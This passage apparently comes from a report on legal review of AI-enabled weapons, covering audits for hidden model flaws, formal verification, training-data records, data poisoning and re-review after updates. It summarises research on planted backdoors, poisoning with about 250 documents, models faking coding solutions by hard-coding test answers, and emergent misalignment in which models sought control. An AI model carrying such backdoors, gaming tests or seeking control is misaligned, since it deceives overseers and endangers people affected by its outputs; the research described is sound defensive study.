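Researchers can measure how well such tools find faults by planting faults for them to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 unwanted tendencies that direct questions usually did not reveal. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which would be alarming in System B.

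The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the version, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had a further model write many varied openings for the flawed version to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. That tool needs no access to the version's internal workings.

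Tools that examined or altered the internals did less well. They helped with some groups of models and made results worse with others. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but in one case the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with one and only 1 of 16 without. Features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about those subjects. Two methods based only on prompting each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

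Evidence from inside a model is also useful only to someone who can interpret it. In another case, the autoencoder found a feature connected with the format of programming problems. The model's planted flaw was to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. The investigator had a good clue but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the flaw. A ministry's engineers could make the same mistake with a feature labelled "wet soil".

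Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which human investigators also succeeded, with three of four teams discovering a language model's hidden objective. These audits show that investigators can find a planted flaw, sometimes with help from the model's internals, but they don't show what a reviewer may conclude when investigators find nothing.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that System B has a serious hidden flaw. It commissions an audit that finds 58 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that System B is flawed becomes

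$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 0.045$$

The audit has reduced the risk from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models in the study, the average success rate across all the tools was 22 per cent, and at that rate the risk would fall only to about 8 per cent. Both results probably overstate how much an audit would reduce the risk, because the investigator in the study knew that every model had a flaw and was allowed ten guesses, whereas a reviewer does not know whether there is anything to find. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more.

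### What a mathematical proof covers

Mathematical verification can show that a failure is absent, which neither an audit nor a saliency map can do. Engineers define a set of inputs and try to prove that the network behaves acceptably for every one of them. For System A, they might take one picture $x$ of a lorry and allow the brightness of every pixel to vary by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. They would then try to prove that

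$$s(x') < 0.8 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i$$

One common method computes the range of values each unit in the network can output. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible output is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and the largest is $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. Engineers repeat this for every unit in every layer. If the highest possible final score is below 0.8, no picture in the set can trigger a dive.

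Testing could never cover every picture in the set. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and each can take just five brightness levels, there are $5^{10{,}000}$ possible pictures. A proof that covered them all would also rule out successful attacks by an enemy who could change each pixel only within those levels.

The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the method ignores how the numbers are related. The final range may be too wide to prove anything, even if the classifier is stable. Exact methods avoid this problem, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Engineers have had more success with small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks take five inputs, such as distance and direction, so a set of inputs can represent a class of encounters between aircraft.

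System A's classifier takes pixels as input, and small changes in their brightness represent little of what happens in war. Thick haze, a camouflage net or a different model of lorry would all fall outside the set of inputs the proof covers. A proof that the output does not change also does not show that the output is right. The simplified classifier gives the tractor in the ploughed field a score of 0.86. Engineers might prove that no small change in brightness would bring that score below 0.8, but this would mean that the munition dives on the tractor despite any such change.

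Engineers could come closer to the reviewer's concern by using a different set of images, in which the vehicle's pixels stay fixed and the ground can look like anything. In the simplified classifier, the lorry's score would then range from 0.18 to 0.68, which would prove that no background could cause a dive on that lorry. The tractor's score would range from 0.36 to 0.86, so the proof would fail and reveal the classifier's reliance on mud. Current methods probably could not handle a set this large for a full-sized classifier, and each proof would cover only one picture of one vehicle.

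Verification is even less useful for System B. Engineers can define a set of sentences that differ only by certain synonyms, but they have no list of every report with the same meaning and no simple test of whether a target recommendation is acceptable.

### What a reviewer can do with the findings

Of the five questions, interpretability helps most in answering what a system does and which cues it responds to. A confirmed finding that System A responds to mud justifies restricting the system or demanding retraining. Fifty saliency maps that highlight turrets would still not justify approval, because the method may have missed a cue or the images may not have included it. A successful proof rules out a failure, but only within the set of inputs the engineers defined.

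None of these methods can show how often System A errs. Even when engineers know that the classifier relies on mud, the number of wrong dives depends on how many tractors are working in wet fields. Testers still have to measure that, but they now know what to look for. The finding also suggests that existing results from trials on dry ground don't support using the system after heavy rain.

Officers could also use the finding if it were put as a simple rule, such as "Do not launch over wet farmland", which they can apply with a map and a weather report. Explanations of individual outputs need more caution. Nobody would see a saliency map from System A before it dived. An attribution graph beside each of System B's recommendations might make officers more confident without making them better at spotting errors, so a ministry should test for this in an exercise before adopting the graphs.

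It is simpler to check whether the system in use is the one that was reviewed, because engineers can compare the two model files directly. If the files differ, saliency maps, features and proofs from the old model do not automatically apply to the new one. After retraining, the classifier may no longer rely on mud, or it may have learned to rely on something else.

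## What the record of a model's training could tell a reviewer

If System A's classifier relies on mud, it learned to do so from photographs in which tanks stood on mud. Engineers can look for that reliance inside the trained model, but anyone who had counted how many tank photographs showed mud could have suspected it before training began. Two kinds of evidence about training, documentation and developmental analysis, might help a reviewer. Documentation is a written record of where the data came from, who labelled them, what the developers left out and which version of the model resulted. Developmental analysis is the study of how a model's abilities formed during training. A manufacturer can supply documentation today, but developmental analysis is still mainly laboratory research on language models.

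### What an inventory of the data would show

Suppose System A's manufacturer gives the reviewer this inventory of its training images:

| Images | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| On mud or churned ground | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| In snow | 300 | 0 |
| From the region where the army expects to fight | 0 | 1,200 |
| Cranes, tractors and timber lorries | – | 150 |

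Classifying every vehicle on mud as armoured and every other vehicle as civilian would be correct for 35,000 of the 40,000 images, or 87.5 per cent, so the ground was a very useful cue during training.

The snow pictures are more worrying than a complete absence of snow would be. All 300 show armoured vehicles, so a classifier could learn to treat snow as a sign of a target, which might cause the weapon to attack a lorry in snow. The gap in the region of expected use has the opposite effect, because a classifier that associates that landscape with civilian traffic would miss tanks there but would seldom cause an attack on a lorry. The collection has only 150 pictures of the civilian vehicles that most resemble military ones, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy.

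The reviewer cannot infer from the inventory what the classifier learned. A classifier that relies on the outline of the hull may recognise lorries in snow well even if its training data included none. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers would all have had the same inventory, yet they behaved differently on degraded images. A high count doesn't guarantee reliable recognition either, since 5,000 pictures of lorries in snow might all come from one car park. The inventory will also have no row for mud if nobody recorded the ground under each vehicle.

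The inventory is still useful for deciding what to test. The reviewer could require test flights over snow-covered lorries, or bar the munition from use in snow until those flights are done. The manufacturer's own test may not help, because developers commonly split one dataset at random into a part for training and a part for testing, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes. A random tenth of this collection would contain about 30 tanks in snow and no lorries in snow, so the test could not show whether the munition would wrongly dive on a lorry there.

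Even careful developers will have gaps in their training data. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on data for autonomous systems, explains that conflict conditions make data hard to collect, and concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. This seems right about individual failures, but an inventory of the training data can at least show where they are more likely.

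### Labels and versions

Training rewards the classifier for matching its labels, so a reviewer also needs the instructions that the manufacturer gave to the people who labelled the images. If those instructions classed every vehicle with armour plate as an "armoured vehicle", an armoured ambulance counted as a target in training. Any test that used the same labels would count a dive on the ambulance as a success, so its accuracy score would not reveal the problem. A lawyer could find it by reading the instructions.

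Labels for System B are harder to assess. If developers train it on old intelligence files in which analysts marked certain men as fighters, the labels record the analysts' judgements, including any prejudice about a district or an age group. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias may affect compliance with distinction, proportionality and especially precautions. SIPRI (2024) traces bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to the way people use a system. Training records are most useful for finding bias from data processing, but they cannot show how officers will use the output.

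An Australian company has kept records of this kind for a military system. Athena AI's classifier identifies signs of surrender, injured people, non-combatants and protected symbols, and alerts an operator that they may not be attacked. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers can trace every neural network in the system to its training data, its training settings and metrics, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass. The project also produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months based on the networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

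Bornstein belongs to the company, so this is a developer's account of its own work. It shows that a small company can keep good records, but good records do not show that the classifier is accurate. The categories also matter, because a system whose developers never labelled a white flag has had no direct training in recognising one. Roberson and colleagues add that Article 36 reviews usually come late in acquisition, and that starting earlier would let lawyers and developers influence the design. An early reviewer of System A could ask for pictures of surrendering crews while the manufacturer is still collecting images.

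A complete record also identifies the model file. Engineers can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the file, and this fingerprint will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single value in the file. If the record links the fingerprint to a version of the data, the training program and its settings, investigators can establish which model flew and how it was made. This is close to what engineers mean by "traceable", which Britain distinguished from accountability in Geneva.

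### Planted documents

Documentation is less effective against data poisoning, in which an enemy plants training examples to create a hidden trigger like the roof symbol.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They planted the documents in the data for pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general text, and trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values written earlier as $\theta$). A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data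 during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on chosen examples.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned pretraining data can leave a harmful hidden behaviour that survives later training on clean data and does not show up in capability tests on clean inputs.

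A reviewer could not realistically find such documents by reading samples. The largest model in the Souly experiment was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If ordinary documents were about as long, the training data contained roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 planted documents.

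Provenance records are more useful here because they show who could have added or changed an example. A ministry that photographed vehicles on its own ranges and logged everyone with access to the files would give an enemy far fewer opportunities to tamper with them than one that collected pictures from the public web. The figure of 250 should not be applied to System A, because all these experiments used language models.

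### Saved checkpoints and sudden changes

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to study how the model's behaviour changed. An engineer who finds that System A dives on tractors could run the same tractor pictures through every checkpoint and see when the mistake appeared. If it appeared just after the developers added a batch of photographs from one muddy range, the engineer would have good reason to suspect those photographs.

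Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint and change one thing. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) does this with Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of language models whose developers released checkpoints. In its experiments, each model continues through its original training data in the original order. System A's manufacturer could use the same method to add pictures of tractors halfway through training and compare the result with the original run.

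Test results from a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, can be misleading. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one training method appeared to improve a 500-million-parameter model's score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at training step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints, the difference was −0.28 points. The copy a manufacturer ships is also a single checkpoint, so a small advantage in its test results may come partly from when the developers happened to stop training.

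Some abilities appear in distinct stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed a language model with about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 training steps, the model learned which word fragment usually follows another. By step 6,500, it had learned common short phrases. Between then and step 17,000, it formed a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. After reading "Sergeant Miller" once, such a mechanism would predict "Miller" when "Sergeant" appeared again.

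Their other model matters more for a weapons review. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a numerical relationship from a few examples. From about step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best ordinary test score would have chosen one less robust to unfamiliar inputs. The result comes from one tiny model on an artificial task, but it gives a reviewer good reason to ask how System A's manufacturer chose the version it shipped, and whether earlier versions did better in haze or snow.

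### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by using the local learning coefficient, a measure from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with many interchangeable settings learn. The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters. Take a trained model with parameters $\theta^*$ and loss $L(\theta^*)$, where the loss is its average error. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ gets very small,

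$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. Here $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

For example, imagine a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, measured from their trained values. If the loss rises as $a^2 + b^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If only $a$ affects the loss, which rises as $a^2$, the acceptable settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10. A lower $\lambda$ means engineers could change the model in more ways without hurting its performance, and in this sense its solution is simpler.

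The theory suggests why a classifier might prefer mud. For an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting against $n$ examples, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the result as a competition between fitting the data and keeping the model simple. Suppose a rule based on mud has a loss of 0.05 and a complexity of $\lambda = 20$, while a rule based on the hull has a loss of 0.04 and $\lambda = 100$. The learner favours the mud rule until it has about 91,000 images, then switches to the hull rule. If the developers add enough images of tractors on mud and tanks on sand to raise the mud rule's loss to 0.09, without changing the other values, the switch comes at about 15,000 images. If the two rules fit the data equally well, the learner never switches.

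This is a good case for collecting counterexamples, but it is not a forecast for System A. Ordinary training only resembles the idealised learner, and nobody can list the rules available to a real classifier, along with their losses and coefficients. Hoogland and colleagues found that most of the stages marked by changes in $\lambda$ coincided with changes in their models' behaviour. However, they looked for those changes after dividing the training into stages, and they do not claim that the stages are universal or that changes in $\lambda$ cause the changes in behaviour.

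The evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied a Pythia model with about a billion parameters as it learned to close nested brackets. They switched components off to find which of the model's 144 mattered. In the final model, ranking the components by the coefficient and by the effect of removing them gave fairly similar orders, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

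Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient. Researchers cannot compute the volume directly, so they sample settings near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises. In the billion-parameter model, the standard procedure moved each value by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were not close to the trained settings. Researchers have applied related methods to models of up to 9 billion parameters, but had no independently identified mechanism to check those results against. A reviewer shown a curve of $\lambda$ for System B's base model could see that something had changed during training, but not whether the change affected how it treats hospitals.

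### Tracing an output to its training examples

An influence function estimates how one output would change if the developers removed one training example and trained the model again. For a training example $z$ and an output of interest $z'$, the estimate is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Each $\nabla L$ lists how the loss on that example would change if engineers slightly adjusted each parameter. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction, which affects how far the parameters would shift without $z$. A large positive value means that learning from $z$ probably helped to produce $z'$. After System A dived on a timber lorry, engineers might use this method to retrieve the ten most influential training images and find that most showed tanks with long barrels beside a forest.

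Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether such lists contain the right examples in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked how many of the ten most influential examples came from the removed sentences, focusing on cases that only the model with the full data got right.

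For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86 per cent. For two other patterns it reached 51 per cent at most, and for words like "himself" only 30 per cent, though an ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly. For facts, no method exceeded 35 per cent. Many of the other retrieved examples were still relevant in some way. Of those retrieved for facts in the Wikipedia model, two-thirds mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

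These scores also depended on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and for some patterns the correct sentence alone was not enough. Engineers investigating System B could not always make that comparison, because they might not know whether its recommendation was correct.

The method's formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which seldom happens with neural networks. The effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, and it can fail to reveal the effect of a group of examples. Removing one of System A's 17,000 muddy photographs would change almost nothing, even if together they had taught the classifier to rely on mud. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of changing the data.

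Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, got a more encouraging result with a related method. They studied a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. This model gave too much credit to long, elaborately formatted answers. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected this bias, gave the pairs new weights and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

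As a side effect, the change reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on one set of easy comparisons, which involved safety-related requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. So the training data helped explain a failure in a fairly large model, but only after a benchmark had revealed it.

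### When narrow training has broad effects

A ministry that fine-tunes System B on its own reports may also change how the system behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the fine-tuning data presented the same code as material for a security course. A reviewer who had only the code samples could not have told the two training sets apart, so documentation has to preserve the context of each example as well as its content.

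*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, but that its form depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. Researchers do not yet know why such narrow training affects behavior so widely.

Part of the explanation may lie in the model before fine-tuning. The persona study identified a small set of activation patterns that already existed in the original model. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations recurred in every one of its separately fine-tuned models.

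None of these experiments used military reports, and most of their training data was plainly bad, so they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning would corrupt System B. But a ministry's archive could also contain bad examples, such as recommendations that left out the estimate of civilian harm because staff were in a hurry. After fine-tuning, testers should compare the model with the original on tasks that the new data did not cover.

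### Whether the history predicts untested behaviour

The most ambitious use of a training record would be to predict what a model will do in conditions nobody has tested. This would fill the main gap left by test results. The argument is that training forms a model's abilities, researchers can study that process, and someone who understands it can therefore predict how those abilities will work in new conditions. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

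There is good evidence that training data shape a model's abilities. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences relevant to one grammatical pattern from their largest training set, accuracy on that pattern fell from 86 to 54 per cent. The link was much weaker for facts, where accuracy in the Wikipedia model fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers reweighted the training data of a small language model to speed up or delay the formation of the mechanism for repeated patterns. They also used the method to choose which of two algorithms another model learned for checking brackets. But the differences in behaviour among D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers show that data alone do not determine the outcome.

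Researchers can also observe some abilities forming, most clearly in models with a few million parameters. Methods that link data to internal structure have given sensible results in somewhat larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) examined how a 14-million-parameter model responds to changes in its data and identified 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. About half of the 510 matched features that sparse autoencoders had found. This agreement is reassuring evidence about what a model has learned, but it doesn't show how the model will behave on a new kind of input.

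Predicting untested behaviour from a model's training history has the least support. The closest result comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which used a model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But the researchers gave the model the same questions they later used to judge it, and a reviewer cannot do this for conditions that nobody has thought of.

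None of these experiments involved a weapon, and the developmental ones used text or artificial number problems. There is less evidence for image models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes a poisoning method, Infusion, that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. It changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, which suggests that influence estimates may be more dependable for a classifier like System A's than for a language model. This result does not show that they can predict how a classifier will respond to an unfamiliar lorry in freezing fog.

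System A's manufacturer could test the argument. Before any trials, its engineers would take 20 conditions absent from the training data and predict, using only the training record and saved checkpoints, the five in which the classifier will make the most false dives. Testers would then fly the system in all 20. The chance of guessing the right five is 1 in 15,504, so a correct prediction would be unlikely to be luck, and several successes with different classifiers would justify giving such predictions some weight. Until somebody does this, a reviewer can use the training record to choose tests and restrictions, but should not treat it as a substitute for trials.

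### When a company keeps the base model's data secret

System B's ministry probably did not train the system's underlying language model. If a company supplied that model without its training data, the ministry can document only its own fine-tuning. If the company used 260 billion tokens, as for the largest model in the Souly experiment, and the ministry added 50 million, the ministry's records would cover about 0.02 per cent of the text. Fine-tuning affects behaviour far out of proportion to this share, as the insecure code showed, but the records would not show whether the base model had learned from poisoned documents or unreliable accounts of the enemy.

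The remaining options depend on what the company provides. With the model file, engineers can calculate a fingerprint, examine the internal activations and compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. They can estimate the influence of the ministry's own examples but not of the secret ones. They could also estimate the local learning coefficient of the finished model, but they would need earlier checkpoints to see how it changed during training. If the company runs the model on its own computers and gives the ministry only the answers, the ministry has to trust the company even for the fingerprint.

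Contracts might give reviewers more information, though trade secrets complicate this. The company could search its own data for sources that an enemy could have edited, or for the examples that most influenced a worrying output, and report the results to the reviewer. This would be better than nothing, but the ministry would need a way to check the search. For instance, it could secretly arrange for an outside auditor to plant harmless test documents in the data and see whether the company finds them.

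A ministry could instead build on a model whose training history is public. Pythia's developers released its data, code and many checkpoints, so researchers often use it to study how models change during training. Even a public history may be difficult to use. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) left out Pythia's later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to have become unstable. Models with records this open are also generally less capable than the best commercial ones, so a ministry that chose one for its documentation might get a model that makes more mistakes.

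System A can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its manufacturer may have started from a general image network that another company trained, as Shaya did with radar images, and then added 40,000 pictures of vehicles. Even if the inventory of those pictures is complete and accurate, the classifier could still rely on a cue from the earlier training. A reviewer should ask whether the manufacturer trained the classifier from scratch and, if not, obtain whatever is known about the original network.

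## When the system changes after review

The artillery shell that soldiers fire is, for practical purposes, the same design that passed legal review. Manufacturers rarely modify it, and when they do, an engineer can usually say what the change does. A post for arms developers by the barristers of Pump Court Chambers describes this as a "natural finish line" that AI-enabled systems lack, because manufacturers keep retraining and patching them. The post also advertises the author's services, but its description of the problem is accurate. A reviewer who approves System A approves one model file, inside one version of the software, for stated conditions of use, and any of these can change within weeks.

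### Five ways an approval goes out of date

Retraining produces a different model, for which the old test results are only indirect evidence.

A software update can change what the munition attacks without altering the classifier. If the manufacturer lowers System A's threshold for diving from 0.8 to 0.7, only one number changes, but the munition will now attack a lorry that scores 0.75.

New data can have a similar effect on System B. Suppose a headquarters connects it to a database of telephone records. The language model and its instructions stay the same, but the system now recommends people based on whom they called. Nobody tested it on that kind of evidence.

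The army may move a system to a new theatre without changing the system itself. For example, the reviewer approved System A for a desert in summer, but the army ships it to wet farmland, where its reliance on mud matters. Pump Court Chambers lists a different environment or class of target among the changes that can reopen the legal assessment, because reviewers must judge a weapon by its expected use.

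The hardest case is a system that keeps learning after deployment. It changes without a new release that a reviewer could inspect, and two copies that learn from different data may behave differently.

The law can also change while the weapon stays the same. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again when its international obligations change, for example when it joins a new treaty.

### When a changed weapon counts as new

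Article 36 covers a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but the Protocol does not define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide includes existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function and weapons modified after passing a review. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in 2016 and promised another review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

Buchan, who quotes both documents, prefers a narrower test. He treats an existing weapon as new when it has been materially changed, and reviewers must judge case by case whether a change is material. If a state has software that passively defends its networks and modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, the state must review the software again. It does not need a new review if it makes an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan concludes that states do not have to review AI-enabled weapons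 continuously while they are in service.

Buchan gives two examples of the view he rejects. According to Australia's official guide, legal review of autonomous weapons will run from a system's inception through its acquisition and continue "during its in-service use". The second example is a 2023 article in which Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders also favour review throughout a system's life.

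Buchan's reading of the law seems better, because a duty to review new weapons does not naturally become a duty to keep reviewing old ones. But his test works only if someone can tell whether a change is material. This is easy when software starts attacking other people's networks, but harder with his lighter drone. The drone might vibrate differently or fly higher, so that its camera sends the classifier images unlike those it was tested on. A change that looks purely mechanical could then affect which vehicles the drone attacks.

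For a learned model, engineers usually have to test a change before anyone knows whether it is material. A ministry that follows Buchan would therefore still need technical checks throughout the system's service, and would call in the lawyers when those checks found a material change. This is close to what the Australian approach would require in practice, though the two may still differ on whether lawyers must look at the system again when the checks find no material change.

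### Significant, substantial or material

Governments argued about the same threshold in Geneva in September 2026. One clause of the draft text dealt with reviewing new autonomous weapons. A second dealt with reviewing further development or modifications with a "substantial" impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 2 September, Russia wanted to delete the second clause, arguing that the idea of a legal review already covered it. Pakistan replied that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the word "substantial" so that minor amendments would not automatically lead to a review.

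The United States proposed deleting the clause or replacing it with a test based on legal consequences. Under that test, states should review a modification that could make every use of the system unlawful or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used".

According to the United Nations transcript, Britain suggested "material impact" that afternoon because lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with materiality. Mozambique also thought "material" was clearer, and Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about "substantial". Ukraine was willing to reword the clause but not to merge it with the first, because it saw a separate rule on modifications as a safeguard against misuse. The Utrecht speaker proposed that states review such changes to ensure "continued compliance" with international law as a whole.

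The British wording would be easier to apply than the American one. Engineers can measure whether an update has changed what System A identifies as a tank, and they can do so before any lawyer works out the consequences. Under the American test, someone must first suspect a legal consequence, and people may not suspect one when an update looks like an improvement.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Delegations kept changing the document until they adopted it, so "material" is best cited as the wording of that draft. The word has no numerical threshold either, so a ministry still has to decide how large a change in behaviour is material.

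Another clause dealt with systems that alter their own mission parameters, such as the area, duration or types of target that people have set. In the version discussed in January, a system could not "significantly" modify these without human intervention. Some participants were concerned about that wording, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The word could be read as permitting smaller changes, such as System A extending its own forty-minute limit to forty-five. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day of the talks that it did not read the clause as preventing a system from acting autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

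Even a strict version of this clause would not cover most of the ways a learned model can change. If System A's classifier began to identify milk tankers as armoured vehicles, the munition could attack a tanker inside the authorised area, within the time limit and under the heading "armoured vehicles".

### An update that looks like an improvement

Suppose System A's classifier is right on 97 per cent of 10,000 test passes, and an update raises this to 98 per cent, so errors fall from 300 to 200. The update may have corrected 100 of the old errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected more than 100 and introduced new ones.

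| Passes | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected | 100 | 300 |
| Old errors that remain | 200 | 0 |
| New errors | 0 | 200 |
| Total errors after the update | 200 | 200 |

In the last column, the update corrected every old error and introduced 200 new ones, so 2 per cent of all cases are newly wrong. If exactly 200 of the passes involved milk tankers, the new version might dive on every tanker the old version flew past, and the overall score would still rise to 98 per cent.

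The kind of error can also change. The 300 old errors might all have been missed tanks, while the 200 new ones might all be attacks on civilian vehicles. A legal reviewer would then have to consider the more accurate version much worse.

A manufacturer could reveal most of this with one more figure, the share of passes on which the two versions disagree. Let $b$ be the share of passes that are newly wrong and $c$ the share that are newly right. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, so $c - b = 0.01$. Because the munition either dives or does not, one version must be right whenever they disagree, so the disagreement rate is $D = b + c$. Combining the two gives

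$$b = \frac{D - 0.01}{2}$$

If the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of passes, the new version makes no new errors. If they disagree on 5 per cent, the new version gets 2 per cent of all passes wrong that the old version got right, and the reviewer should ask to see those passes.

### What to test again

Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they know where the two versions behave alike. Let $f_{\text{old}}$ be the share of civilian vehicles on which the old version dives, and let $g$ be the share on which only the new version dives. Then

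$$f_{\text{new}} \le f_{\text{old}} + g$$

because the new version can dive only on vehicles that the old one would also have attacked or on vehicles that the old one would have spared.

Suppose the old version made 300 clean passes over civilian vehicles in the desert, which supports a failure rate of under 1 per cent. Engineers then run both versions on 3,000 stored images of civilian vehicles, taken by the munition's own camera in the same conditions. They find no image on which only the new version would dive, so $g$ is under 0.1 per cent. The reviewer can therefore put the new version's failure rate at under 1.1 per cent without another flight. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the reviewer can have at least 90 per cent confidence in the result, provided the images are independent and represent the desert fairly.

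This calculation also shows where the old evidence no longer applies. Testers need new flights in any conditions missing from the stored images, and over any type of vehicle that the new version dives on but the old one did not. They should also fly over ambulances and other protected vehicles after every retraining, because few stored images are likely to include them.

After that, testers should spread their flights over many types of vehicle. Ten passes over each of 40 civilian types would take five days at 80 passes a day. Ten passes over one type without a dive are far too few to support an approval by themselves, but if the new version dives on every milk tanker, testers will see it on their first pass over one.

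Software engineers call this kind of check a regression test. They keep a set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly and run every new version on it to see whether anything has become worse. When the system makes a mistake in use, that case should be added to the set. Some of the cases should stay hidden from the developers, like the independent test set that the Pentagon's manual requires.

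Engineers should compare each update with the version the lawyers reviewed, as well as with the previous release. If each of twelve monthly updates changes 0.5 per cent of outputs, none may seem material, but after a year up to 6 per cent of outputs could differ from those of the approved version.

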